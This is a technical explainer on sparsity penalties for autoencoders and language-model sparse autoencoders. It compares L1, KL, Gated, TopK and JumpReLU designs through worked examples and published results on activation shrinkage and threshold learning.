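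### A comparison on pictures of clothes

Géron's notebook *Autoencoders and GANs*, which accompanies the textbook, trains sigmoid autoencoders on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 28 × 28 greyscale pictures of clothing. It uses 55,000 pictures for training and 5,000 for validation. The encoder has a layer of 100 units followed by the sigmoid layer, and the decoder has another layer of 100 units before its output. The notebook plots the pooled activation histogram and the unit-mean histogram for the validation pictures, each with ten bars of width 0.1.

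Without a penalty, activations close to 0 or 1 are the most common, and most units have an average close to 0.5. Géron concludes that each unit tends to be about equally likely to be near 0 or near 1, though a few are on almost all the time.

With a KL penalty (weight 0.05, target 0.1), about 70% of all activations are below 0.1, and about 90% of the units average between 0.1 and 0.2. The target lies exactly on the boundary between the first two bars, so units averaging 0.099 and 0.101 would fall in different bars. Nearly all the units are above the target, as the argument about g suggests. By the exact equation, an average between 0.1 and 0.2 corresponds to g/β between 0 and 0.625.

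The pooled histogram is far from binary. If the overall average is 0.12, for example, units that were always fully on or off would have 88% of their activations below 0.1. With only 70% below 0.1, the other 30% can average at most 0.4, so many of them must be in the middle of the range.

The notebook's validation losses don't isolate the effect of the penalty, because its network without a penalty has 30 sigmoid units and its networks with penalties have 300. The KL network's lower loss, 0.3053 against 0.3092 for the small network, is therefore not evidence that the penalty improves reconstruction. probml's *Autoencoders (using MLP and CNN) for (fashion) MNIST*, from the code repository for Kevin Murphy's textbooks, repeats the experiment with 300 sigmoid units in all three networks. These are its validation results after ten passes through the training data.

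| Penalty | Validation loss | Rounded accuracy | Wrong pixels per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2954 | 0.925 | 59 |
| L1, weight 0.001 | 0.3210 | 0.908 | 72 |
| KL, weight 0.05, target 0.1 | 0.3054 | 0.917 | 65 |

The rounded accuracy is the share of pixels that match after rounding both the picture and its copy to black or white. The loss is binary cross-entropy, which treats a pixel's brightness as a probability. Even a perfect copy of a mid-grey pixel has a loss of 0.69, so the validation loss can't reach zero, and the differences between the rows matter more than they appear to when compared with 0.3.

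Keras adds the penalty to the loss that it reports, including the validation loss, so the second column includes both reconstruction error and the penalty. The rounded accuracy excludes the penalty, so we can use it to estimate the penalty's share of the loss. The network without a penalty had a validation loss of 0.3054 and an accuracy of 0.9171 after five passes. The KL network reached the same loss and almost the same accuracy (0.9169) after ten, so nearly all of its loss must be reconstruction error.

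In the same comparison for L1, using the smoother training figures, the loss is about 0.004 higher than that of an equally accurate network without a penalty. At a penalty weight of 0.001, this gap implies a total activation of about 4 per picture, or an average of a little over 0.01 across the 300 units. By this rough estimate, the average activation of an L1 unit is about a tenth of the KL target.

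The KL penalty's weight of 0.05 in the table is effectively 0.05/32, or about 0.0016. In TensorFlow 2, Keras divides activation penalties by the batch size before adding them to the loss. This suits L1, which Keras sums over the batch, so the result is λ times the average L1 per picture. But the KL code in both notebooks already averages over the batch, so the division makes the penalty too small by a factor of 32, the batch size. Using 0.05 in a program without this division would make the penalty 32 times as strong, and doubling the batch size in Keras would halve the effective weight.

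With the corrected weight, the KL penalty's gradient is about 0.001 for a unit with an average activation of 0.2, the same as L1's. Below 0.2, the KL gradient shrinks, reaching zero at 0.1, while the L1 gradient stays the same. The L1 network therefore has a sparser code, which is enough to explain its lower accuracy. Géron writes that the KL approach often gives better results, but the table isn't a fair test of this claim because the two networks differ in sparsity.

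It also doesn't show how much of the accuracy loss is permanent. All three validation losses were still falling by about 0.002 per pass when training stopped, and a penalty may only slow training down. There is also only one run of each kind. Géron's L1 and KL runs agree with probml's to within 0.0002, but both notebooks set the same random seed, so the agreement is little evidence of how much the results would vary.

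*Autoencoders, GANs, and Diffusion Models*, Géron's notebook for the book's third edition, switches to squared error and lowers both weights by a factor of ten, to 0.0001 for L1 and 0.005 for KL. KL again has the lower final validation loss, 0.0099 against 0.0111 for L1, but the losses again include the penalties and the sparsity isn't matched.

### Penalising the whole distribution

A penalty can also act directly on the shape of the histogram, which the average alone does not determine. Rippel and Adams (2013) used such a penalty in *High-Dimensional Probability Estimation with Deep Density Models*, where they built a model that estimates how probable a given image is. Their hidden layer has as many sigmoid units as the input has dimensions, and they needed each unit's activations to follow a known distribution.

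They objected to L1 for three reasons. It can't distinguish activity spread evenly over the inputs from activity in a fixed set of units that are always active while the others never are. When reconstruction has little weight, L1 is lowest if every input maps to zero, so it makes some activations vanish by squeezing all of them into a small region. Getting a particular degree of sparsity also requires a search over penalty weights.

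They chose a Beta distribution as the target. Beta distributions cover the range from 0 to 1 and have two parameters, α and β (unrelated to the penalty weight), with a mean of α/(α + β). In one experiment on handwritten digits, the target was Beta(0.02, 0.2), which has a mean of 0.091. This target puts about 87% of activations below 0.1, 6% above 0.9 and 7% in between. It is much closer to on–off than the activations in Géron's KL network, although the averages are similar.

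The penalty works in three steps. For each unit, the code computes the mean μ and variance σ² of the activations. It finds the Beta distribution with that mean and variance, whose parameters add up to

$$\hat\alpha + \hat\beta = \frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{\sigma^2} - 1$$

It then computes the KL divergence between this distribution and the target in both directions and adds the two. The sum of the distribution's parameters measures how steady the unit is. This sum is 0 for a fully on–off unit, infinite for a perfectly steady one, and 0.22 for the target above. The penalty becomes infinite for both extreme units, even if their means match the target and a penalty on the average alone would be zero.

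The fitted distribution depends only on the mean and variance, so the penalty is still the same for two histograms that agree on both. Rippel and Adams also apply the penalty across the units for each input. This penalizes the bunched code from the first section, in which a few inputs activate every unit and the rest activate none.

A sharply peaked target makes training difficult because once the activations match its histogram, it is very hard to change which inputs produce the high values. Rippel and Adams therefore started with an easy, single-humped target whose parameters were both above 1, such as Beta(2, 20). They moved gradually to the final target, changing the parameters each time the activations came close enough to the current target, and kept the mean constant. From Beta(2, 20) to Beta(0.02, 0.2), the standard deviation grows from 0.06 to 0.26 while the mean stays at 0.091,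 so a penalty on the average activation would be the same at every stage.

They also set the initial biases to log(α/β), which is −2.3 for this target, so that a unit with no other input starts at the target mean. For the ordinary KL penalty, the corresponding bias is log(ρ/(1 − ρ)), which avoids the initial fall in mean activation from 0.5.

Rippel and Adams warn that small activations of sigmoid units can matter even when the histogram has a tall bar near zero, because a deep decoder can tell small values apart and so undo the sparsity. To prevent this, they set every activation below a small threshold to exactly zero. The Fashion-MNIST networks have no such threshold, and their decoder has an extra layer, so some of the 70% of activations below 0.1 may still carry information about the picture.

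## What does an L1 penalty do to the size of the activations?

As the one-unit problem above showed, an L1 penalty lowers all surviving activations by the same amount.

### Soft thresholding

Let t be the activation that would reconstruct an input best. Suppose the unit's decoder direction has length 1 and is at right angles to those of the other active units. Setting the activation to a then adds (t − a)² to the squared error and λa to the penalty, so the best a is the one that minimises

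$$(t-a)^2 + \lambda a, \qquad a \ge 0$$

The slope of this expression is 2(a − t) + λ, which is zero at a = t − λ/2. If t is below λ/2, the slope is positive for every allowed a, and the best choice is a = 0. Hence

$$a = \max(0,\; t - \lambda/2)$$

Statisticians call this rule soft thresholding. With λ = 0.4, true values of 1.0, 0.3 and 0.1 become 0.8, 0.1 and 0, losses of 20%, 67% and 100%. If a ReLU unit's pre-activation equals t, lowering its bias by λ/2 implements the rule exactly.

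The amount the L1 penalty subtracts depends on how the loss is written. The loss in the earlier one-unit problem had a factor of 1/2 on the squared error, so the penalty subtracted λ. If the code instead averages the squared error over the d entries of the input vector, the penalty subtracts λd/2.

To see how the penalty changes a histogram of activations, suppose the true nonzero activations follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, so weak ones are the most common.

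| λ | Amount subtracted | Share of true activations set to zero | 0.3 becomes | 1 becomes | 3 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% | 0.3 | 1 | 3 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 18% | 0.1 | 0.8 | 2.8 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 39% | 0 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 63% | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The spike at zero grows with λ, and all the other activations shift left by the same amount. Cutting off the left end of an exponential distribution and sliding the rest back to zero gives the same distribution again. The surviving activations therefore have a mean of 1 in every row, and a histogram of only the nonzero values looks the same at every λ, even if shrinkage is severe. Shrinkage is easier to see for a unit that is either off or clearly on, because the hump of "on" values keeps its shape and moves towards zero.

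The shift also produces many very small activations, since a true value just above λ/2 ends up just above zero. Each of these adds one to L0 but contributes almost nothing to the reconstruction.

When two active units have directions with a cosine of c, the same calculation shows that each activation shrinks by λ/(2(1 + c)). With λ = 0.4, that is 0.13 at a cosine of 0.5 and 0.4 at a cosine of −0.5, so activations shrink more when the directions point partly against each other.

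### Measuring shrinkage in language-model SAEs

Wright and Sharkey (2024), in *Fixing Feature Suppression in SAEs*, derive the same subtraction for an SAE with a single unit. They assume the input contains one concept, which is present with probability p and always has strength g. The error and the penalty are both nonzero only when the concept is present, so p multiplies both and cancels. The SAE should therefore learn an activation of g minus a constant, however rare the concept is.

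They then trained SAEs with 2,048 units on Pythia-70M, a small language model with six layers. The inputs were 512-entry vectors from the residual stream, the running vector that each layer reads and adds to. The squared error was averaged over the entries and the penalty weight was 0.002, so the constant is 0.002 × 512 / 2 ≈ 0.51. The reconstructions were on average 84% to 89% as long as the inputs after each of the first five layers, and 99.5% as long after the sixth.

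Wright and Sharkey repaired a trained SAE by freezing its encoder, so that the same units kept firing on the same inputs, and then training the decoder and a scaling factor for each unit without any penalty. The reconstructions grew to between 92% and 98% of the length of the inputs in the first five layers, and the mean squared error fell by 9%. A model predicts text less well when its own vectors are replaced with reconstructions, and the repair removed 24% of that damage, measured by perplexity. Training only the scaling factors reduced the error by 6% and the damage by 16%. When they also trained parts of the encoder, L0 rose sharply because no penalty kept units off.

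If L1 subtracts a constant, weak units should need the largest scaling factors, and they did. In the fifth layer, the correlation between a unit's scaling factor and the logarithm of its average strength was −0.71. When the correction was measured as an amount added instead of a factor, the correlation was only −0.08, as expected from a constant subtraction. But the scaling factor also correlated with the logarithm of firing frequency (0.79, or 0.65 after controlling for strength). The one-unit argument can't explain why units that fired more often needed more correction.

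The ratio of lengths is also a flawed measure of shrinkage because it can fall below 1 when there is none. Suppose an input is the sum of three perpendicular directions with strengths 1.0, 0.3 and 0.1. An SAE that reconstructs the first perfectly and misses the other two has a length ratio of 0.95, even though the one activation it uses is exactly right.

Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, used a measure that avoids this problem, the relative reconstruction bias γ:

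$$\gamma = \frac{\text{average of } \|\hat{x}\|^2}{\text{average of } \hat{x}\cdot x}$$

1/γ is the single scaling factor that minimizes the squared error of the reconstructions. If γ is below 1, the reconstructions are too small. In the example, the SAE that misses two directions has a γ of exactly 1. With soft thresholding at λ = 0.4, the activations are 0.8, 0.1 and 0, and γ is 0.65/0.83 ≈ 0.78. Rescaling by 1/0.78 cuts the squared error from 0.09 to 0.04. Some error remains because rescaling corrects the strong activation almost perfectly but raises the weak one only to 0.13 instead of 0.3.

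Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared ordinary L1 SAEs with a new design, the Gated SAE, on several language models. The table gives some of their results for the residual stream at layer 20 of Google's Gemma-7B. Loss recovered is 100% if the language model predicts text as well from the reconstructions as from its own vectors, and 0% if it predicts as badly as it does when its vectors are replaced with zeros.

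| Design | Penalty weight | L0 | γ | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 0.00012 | 10.4 | 0.773 | 91.9% |
| L1 | 0.00009 | 16.0 | 0.810 | 94.5% |
| L1 | 0.00005 | 27.8 | 0.879 | 97.2% |
| Gated | 0.0009 | 10.0 | 1.003 | 96.7% |
| Gated | 0.0007 | 15.6 | 0.997 | 97.7% |
| Gated | 0.0005 | 28.0 | 0.997 | 98.5% |

A stronger L1 penalty lowers γ, as expected from soft thresholding, while γ for the Gated SAEs stays within 1% of 1. The penalty weights aren't comparable between the designs, because the L1 runs divided the squared error by the average squared length of the inputs. The Gated SAEs also had a third fewer units, 131,072 against 196,608, to offset the extra compute needed to train them.

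The pattern does not hold at weak penalties. One L1 SAE at the same layer, with a weight of 0.000015, has a γ of 2.18, so its reconstructions are about twice as long as they should be. Only 9% of its units were alive. Rajamanoharan and colleagues had trouble training some of these SAEs, and such runs are weak evidence about the effect of the penalty itself.

Correlated inputs seem to make shrinkage worse. In *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026) found that a plain L1 SAE's activations on Pythia-70M shrank by up to about 25% at an L0 of about 22. They attribute this to the large penalty needed to keep units with similar directions from firing together.

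### Separating whether a unit fires from how strongly

An ordinary ReLU unit fires only when its pre-activation is positive, and the size of the pre-activation determines how strongly it fires. The L1 penalty usefully reduces the number of units that fire, but it also makes the activations of the remaining units too small.

A Gated SAE computes two numbers for each unit:

$$\text{gate} = W(x-b') + b_{\text{gate}}, \qquad \text{magnitude} = \text{ReLU}\big(e^{r}\,W(x-b') + b_{\text{mag}}\big)$$

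The activation equals the magnitude if the gate is positive and zero otherwise. The gate and the magnitude use the same encoder direction, so the design adds only two parameters per unit, a second bias and the scale r. The penalty applies only to the gate. Suppose W(x − b′) is 1.0, 0.3 and 0.1 on three inputs, with a gate bias of −0.2, a magnitude bias of 0 and r = 0. The gates are 0.8, 0.1 and −0.1, and the activations are 1.0, 0.3 and 0. As under soft thresholding, the unit is off on the third input, but the other two activations keep their full size.

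A gate is either open or closed, which provides no gradient, so the penalty is λ times the sum of the positive gate values. This penalty alone would close the gates. Rajamanoharan and colleagues therefore add a second reconstruction error, computed as if the positive gate values were the activations. The gate values still shrink, but the final reconstruction doesn't use them. The second reconstruction also uses a frozen copy of the decoder, so that the shrunken values can't influence the decoder directions. Results got worse when they unfroze the copy. The extra reconstruction increases the compute needed for each training step by 50%.

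The result is equivalent to JumpReLU, a single ReLU-like function with a jump. In the example, the unit outputs zero when its magnitude is below 0.2 and the full value otherwise. Its histogram has a spike at zero, a gap up to 0.2, and the remaining activations at their original values.

On a one-layer language model, Rajamanoharan and colleagues froze the encoder and decoder directions of a trained L1 SAE and learned only a new scale and bias for each unit. This removed the shrinkage but closed only a small part of the gap to the Gated SAE. The rest of the gap must come from better directions, so the L1 penalty also distorts what the units learn to represent. This fits with the modest 9% that Wright and Sharkey gained from their repair.

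In a further experiment that supports this, Rajamanoharan and colleagues discarded the encoders and used a search algorithm to find a good sparse code for each input from the decoder directions alone. Directions from an SAE trained at an L0 of about 100 gave better codes with 10 active units than directions from one trained at an L0 of about 10. They caution that this may partly reflect how L0 counts faint activations. Human raters, who didn't know which design a unit came from, found the Gated units about as interpretable as the L1 units. The Gated units scored 0.13 higher on average on a scale from 0 to 2, with a 90% interval for the difference from 0 to 0.26.

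### Penalties that level off

Another approach keeps the ordinary ReLU unit and changes the penalty so that it rises steeply near zero and then flattens. Such a penalty comes closer to counting active units than to adding up their sizes. In February 2024, Anthropic reported on the penalty

$$\frac{A}{B}\tanh(Ba)$$

Its slope is A at zero, the same as an L1 penalty of weight A, and approaches zero for strong activations. *Experiments with an alternative method to promote sparsity in sparse autoencoders*, a LessWrong post, tests a/(a + ε), which also levels off. The table shows the result of each rule for the same three true values. All the penalties have a slope of 0.4 at zero, with B = 5 and ε = 0.2.

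| True value | L1 | tanh | a/(a + ε) | Gate that opens at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.0 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.3 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Anthropic found that SAEs with the tanh penalty had a better balance of L0 and loss recovered than L1 SAEs, often by a wide margin. But the tanh SAEs' units were much harder to interpret, apparently because more of them fired often, some on more than 10% of inputs. Adjusting A and B and making small changes to the architecture didn't help.

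One theory was that L1 limits frequently active units because it also penalises strong activations. The simplest version of this theory implies that a strong enough tanh penalty would remove these units too, but it didn't, and Anthropic set the method aside.

Anthropic became less sure of this verdict in June 2024, when it compared L1 SAEs with Gated and TopK SAEs, both of which avoid shrinkage. At an L0 of about 38, the L1 SAE had 360 units that fired on more than one token in 1,000, and the Gated SAE had 4,998. Anthropic's staff scored 100 units without knowing which SAE each came from and saw no clear difference in quality. They found dozens of units that fired on over 10% of tokens and mostly made no sense, but only at a high L0, such as in a TopK SAE with 100 active units. They concluded that the units that fired often under tanh may not have been as bad as they had thought, at least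 in large SAEs with a low L0.

The LessWrong experiment had a similar result on GPT-2 small. Of five SAEs trained with the a/(a + ε) penalty, three had a lower L0 and a lower mean squared error than a published L1 SAE. The best of the three had a 6% lower L0 and a 30% lower error. One of the five also had seven units that fired on more than 20% of tokens, while the L1 SAE had none. Several of these units seemed to track a token's position in the text.

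The new penalty was only partly responsible for the improvement, because the loss also included a term that discouraged units from firing on fewer than one token in 100,000. Without that term, at least half the units died and the error was several times higher, much as with L1 alone. Keeping the term but replacing the new penalty with an ordinary L1 penalty roughly doubled L0 at a similar error.

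The Hoyer-square penalty is the square of the L1 norm divided by the squared L2 norm. It equals k when k units are equally active and the rest are off, and shrinking all the activations by the same factor does not change it. For activations of 1.0, 0.3 and 0.1, it is 1.4²/1.1 ≈ 1.78. Its slope there is positive for the two weaker units and negative for the strongest, so it still distorts the activations, but by lowering weak ones and raising strong ones instead of shrinking them all.

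A forum user tested this penalty on a model trained on records of the board game Othello. The test counted the units that could each identify the state of one square on the board, out of 180 possible combinations of square and state. An L1 SAE had 29 such units, one with the Hoyer-square penalty had 21, and one with a smoothed version of L0 had 38. Without any penalty, there was one such unit. These are the best of a few hand-tuned runs at different levels of sparsity, so the ranking is weak evidence, and the user says much the same.

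Chaudhry and colleagues keep L1 but give each unit its own weight. They track every unit's average activation and multiply its penalty by the square root of a reference value divided by that average, with limits at 0.01 and 10. This is meant to remove almost all of the penalty from units with a high average. They also add a small squared L2 term.

The formula doesn't quite allow this, however. The reference is the mean of the top 5% of averages, so at least 95% of units have a multiplier of 1 or more. On Pythia-70M the top 5% is about 205 units, so no unit's average can exceed 205 times the reference, and no multiplier can fall below 1/√205 ≈ 0.07. The measurements also show some remaining shrinkage. At an L0 of about 128, their SAE scores 0.876 and TopK scores 0.954, where 1 means no shrinkage. At that L0, their SAE has fewer dead units (3% against 12%) but explains less of the variance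 (85% against 90%).

### Why a penalty on size can still help

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found a use for the penalty on size, which all these methods treat as an unwanted side effect of getting sparsity. They trained SAEs on the same data with different random seeds and checked whether the same units reappeared. They counted a unit as shared between two runs if the other run had a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to its own. They focused on the 50 units whose removal most damaged the language model's predictions.

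| Language model | TopK | Gated | ReLU with L1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 5.5% | 11% | 100% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 10% | 86% | 98.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 6% | 47% | 97% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 90% | 63% | 95% |

The ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty shared 95% to 100% of their top 50 units in all eight models that Delisle and Tan compared. They were somewhat sparser than the TopK SAEs in several models, but repeating the comparison at similar L0 gave almost the same result.

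In many language models, a few entries of the input vectors are enormous, so most of the variance lies along a single direction (97% in the middle of GPT-2). This direction can be reconstructed by one unit pointing along it, or by two units tilted to either side at an angle θ, because their sideways parts cancel. TopK limits only the number of active units, so with 64 allowed, it doesn't penalize using two units instead of one. As a result, each training run ends up with its own set of tilted units.

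These units also look more important than they are. If the input has strength s along the direction, removing one of the two tilted units causes a squared error of s²/(4cos²θ). At θ = 80°, this is 8.3 times the error from removing both, because nothing cancels the remaining unit's sideways part.

An L1 penalty favors a single aligned unit over a pair of tilted units, because the pair has a higher total L1, as shown earlier. At a tilt of 80°, the pair's penalty is almost six times as large.

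A Gated SAE's penalty acts only on the gates, so the parameters that set only the magnitudes receive no gradient from it. Delisle and Tan added a penalty on the activations themselves to Gated SAEs on GPT-2. With a weight of 0.3, sharing among the top 50 rose from 11% to 98%. The fraction of variance unexplained outside the dominant direction fell from 0.157 to 0.146, but L0 rose from 56.8 to 59.9. With a weight of 0.1, sharing rose to 92%, while the unexplained fraction fell to 0.147 and L0 fell to 55.1. Sharing still reached 89% when the extra penalty could change only the magnitude biases and scales, but stayed at 10% when it could change only the shared encoder.

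The same addition worked for TopK, where a weight of 0.3 raised sharing from 6.4% to 94.9% and changed L0 and the error by less than 1%. These weights are small compared with the weight of about 5 that Delisle and Tan's ordinary L1 SAE on GPT-2 needed to reach an L0 of 49. A weight of 0.1 was enough for the Gated SAE, so if both weights multiply the same kind of loss, its shrinkage should be about 50 times smaller.

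An L1 weight that is useful in one training set-up can leave most units dead in another. In a separate GPT-2 experiment with ten seeds and gradient clipping, a weight of 0.3 left a median of 53 of 3,072 units alive, and the top 50 units were almost never shared across seeds.

The benefit also depends on the inputs having a dominant direction. In the last layer of Pythia-1.4B, where the leading direction accounts for only 11% of the variance, TopK SAEs shared 96% of their top units without any penalty on size. In models whose inputs do have a dominant direction, removing it before training and adding it back afterwards raised TopK's sharing to between 73% and 99.5%, also without the penalty.

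## What changes when the number of active units is controlled directly?

An L1 penalty turns units off only by shrinking every activation. Three later designs for language-model SAEs choose the active units by a separate rule, so only the reconstruction error affects how strongly those units fire.

TopK keeps the k largest pre-activations on each input and sets the others to zero. Makhzani and Frey proposed the rule in 2013, and Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues used it at OpenAI to train SAEs with up to 16 million units on GPT-4 activations, as described in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024). Choosing k fixes L0 in advance, so the loss needs no sparsity penalty. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) introduced a variant that keeps the k × B largest pre-activations across a batch of B inputs, so L0 averages k but varies from one input to the next. JumpReLU sets pre-activations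 below a threshold θ to zero. Each unit has its own θ, which is learned during training under a penalty of λ times L0. A Gated SAE is equivalent to an SAE with this kind of cut-off.

### Ten pre-activations under each rule

Here are ten units' pre-activations on one input. The last column shows a ReLU whose bias is lower by 0.5.

| Unit | Pre-activation | ReLU | TopK, k = 3 | JumpReLU, θ = 0.5 | ReLU, bias lower by 0.5 |
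|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| 2 | −0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| 5 | −1.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| 8 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| 10 | −0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **L0** | | 7 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

The ReLU keeps seven units, three of them at 0.4 or below. TopK drops unit 9 because three others are stronger, while JumpReLU keeps it because 0.6 is above the threshold. Lowering the ReLU's bias keeps the same four units as JumpReLU but reduces each activation by 0.5, which is the soft thresholding that an L1 penalty produces.

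A second input has only three positive pre-activations: 2.2, 0.35 and 0.2. TopK keeps all three, including the 0.2, although it dropped a 0.6 on the first input. BatchTopK with k = 3 keeps the six largest values across the two inputs, which are 2.2, 1.9, 1.2, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4. This gives the first input five active units and the second input one.

According to *Priors in Time* (2025), TopK behaves like a penalty whose weight differs for every input, and BatchTopK like one with the same weight for the whole batch. The L0 cut-off in the earlier one-unit problem becomes √λ when the squared error has no factor of 1/2, so we can calculate these weights for the example. TopK's cut-off on the first input is between 0.6 and 0.7, so λ is between 0.36 and 0.49. On the second input, λ must be below 0.04. BatchTopK's cut-off is between 0.35 and 0.4 on both inputs, so λ is between 0.12 and 0.16.

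The histograms of nonzero activations differ accordingly. ReLU with L1 leaves many tiny activations, while a JumpReLU unit, like a Gated one, has no activations between zero and its threshold θ and does not shrink those above θ. Because thresholds differ between units, this gap is clear in a single unit's histogram but blurs when all units are combined. TopK produces fewer small values but no clean gap, because its cut-off changes with every input.

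BatchTopK applies the same cut-off to every input in a batch, and the cut-off changes between batches. After training, researchers replace it with a single fixed threshold for all units, so that an input's activations don't depend on the rest of the batch, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains. The pooled activation histogram then has a gap between zero and the threshold.

### Activations that should have been zero

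The group behind the Gated SAE also developed the JumpReLU SAE. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) motivates it with a toy model of one unit that should detect one concept. The unit's pre-activation is high when the concept is present and low, but sometimes still positive, when it is absent.

Suppose the concept is present on 1% of inputs, and pre-activations are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.2 and a mean of 1 when the concept is present and −0.2 when it is absent.

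| | Fires when absent | Fires when present | Average activation when present |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 15.9% | 100% | 1.0 |
| ReLU, bias lower by 0.5 | 0.02% | 99.4% | 0.5 |
| JumpReLU, θ = 0.5 | 0.02% | 99.4% | 1.0 |

Inputs are absent so often that only 6% of the plain ReLU's firings are correct. The other two versions raise this share to 98%, but the ReLU with the lower bias also halves the activations that matter.

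Some evidence suggests that small activations in real SAEs are often false alarms of this kind. Gao and colleagues automatically generated simple explanations of units from short token patterns. At a similar L0, the patterns matched a share of activations more than 1.5 times as large for TopK units as for ReLU units, with only slightly lower precision. They also found that training a ReLU SAE with a weak L1 penalty and then adding a hard cut-off sometimes works better than training with a stronger penalty.

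### How a JumpReLU unit learns its threshold

Like the gate of a Gated SAE, a threshold has no useful gradient on any one input. The average loss over all inputs does change smoothly with the threshold, since a slightly higher threshold always switches the unit off on a few of them. Rajamanoharan and colleagues derive its slope, where z is the unit's pre-activation:

$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[\text{loss}]}{\partial \theta} = \big(\mathbb{E}[I \mid z = \theta] - \lambda\big)\, p(\theta), \qquad I = 2\theta\, d\cdot(x - \hat{x})$$

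Here d is the unit's decoder direction and p(θ) is the probability density of its pre-activation at the threshold θ.

Suppose we raise θ by a tiny amount δ. The unit goes silent on the inputs whose pre-activations lie between θ and θ + δ, which make up a share p(θ)δ of the data. On each of these inputs L0 falls by one, so the loss falls by λ, but the squared error rises by I. If the direction is perpendicular to those of the other active units and has strength t in the input, the error goes from (t − θ)² to t², a rise of 2θt − θ². (The formula for I gives this result because x̂ includes half of the unit's contribution when the pre-activation is exactly at the threshold.)

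Training raises the threshold when the average I is below λ and lowers it when the average is above λ. If pre-activations are accurate, t = θ and I = θ², so the threshold settles at √λ. A λ of 0.25 gives the threshold of 0.5 in the first table. Increasing λ to 0.4 raises the threshold to 0.63, which switches off unit 9.

False alarms raise the threshold further. Let q be the share of inputs right at the threshold on which the concept is really present, and suppose t equals z on those inputs and 0 on the others. The average I is then (2q − 1)θ². If q is below one half, silencing the unit on these inputs reduces the error as well as L0, so the threshold rises even when λ is zero. For the toy unit, q goes from 5% at a pre-activation of 0.455 to 95% at 0.651, and the threshold settles at these values:

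| λ | Threshold | Share of the concept's occurrences on which the unit still fires |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.56 | 99% |
| 0.1 | 0.57 | 98% |
| 0.3 | 0.62 | 97% |
| 0.6 | 0.78 | 87% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 50% |

A thirtyfold increase in λ hardly moves the threshold while it lies between the two humps of the histogram. Increasing λ further moves the threshold into the hump of real detections and removes some of them. The encoder is fixed in the table, whereas real training also changes the pre-activations.

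The density p(θ) affects how fast the threshold settles, but not where. To estimate the slope, the training code uses kernel density estimation, which infers a smooth density from a finite sample. Its simplest form is a histogram with a single bar of width ε centred on the threshold. The code finds the inputs in a batch of N whose pre-activations fall within that bar, adds up I − λ over them, and divides by Nε. A bar that is too narrow catches too few inputs and makes the estimate noisy, while one that is too wide includes inputs too far from the threshold to be informative about it.

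Rajamanoharan and colleagues scaled the input vectors to an average squared length of 1 and found that ε = 0.001 worked well with batches of 4,096. At those settings, about five inputs per batch would fall in the bar if the toy unit's threshold were at 0, and about one every 70 batches if it were at 0.55. A threshold in the valley between two humps therefore moves slowly. Replacing the rectangular kernel with a triangular or bell-shaped one made little difference to the results.

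In this set-up, the L0 penalty has a gradient only for the thresholds. The encoder and decoder weights learn from the reconstruction error alone, so the penalty does not shrink activations that are above their thresholds.

JumpReLU offers less control over L0 than TopK, since L0 depends on λ only indirectly. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) calls this a major drawback, because reaching a particular L0 takes extensive trial and error. Rajamanoharan and colleagues also tried a penalty of λ(L0/target − 1)², which produced SAEs close to their target L0. However, *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) missed its target of 256 in some runs when it used this penalty and added random noise to the pre-activations. L0 fell to 122 and 203 at the two noisiest settings and was 30% above the target at another.

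### Activation histograms after training

Gao and colleagues report that the histograms of individual TopK units often have several peaks, especially in early layers of the language model. They describe this finding as anecdotal and give no counts. In GPT-2 small, for example, one unit that recurs across their SAEs is active on about 30% of tokens. Its most common activation is between 14.6 and 14.8, and these large values always occur on the first token of a text. Most of its other activations are much smaller, occur later in the text and have no apparent meaning. Gao and colleagues suspect that these smaller activations are interference from the first-token direction.

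This distribution resembles the one in the toy model, with one peak from real detections and another from false alarms. TopK only compares a unit with the other units on the same input, so it can keep a false alarm when the other units' activations are low. A threshold specific to this unit could separate the two peaks.

TopK doesn't shrink activations the way L1 does. When Gao and colleagues kept the same units active but re-optimised the sizes of their activations, these increased on average in ReLU SAEs but not in TopK SAEs. They also plotted a histogram of each unit's average squared activation, a rough measure of its contribution to the reconstruction. On a logarithmic axis, the histogram looked like a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a bell curve.

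Changing the loss shifts these distributions even if k stays the same. In *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets*, Balagansky, Aksenov and colleagues (2025) trained an SAE with 65,536 units on Google's Gemma-2 2B, using a method called HierarchicalTopK. For each input, the method computes a reconstruction from the most active unit alone, then from the two most active, and so on up to 128. The loss is the average error of these reconstructions.

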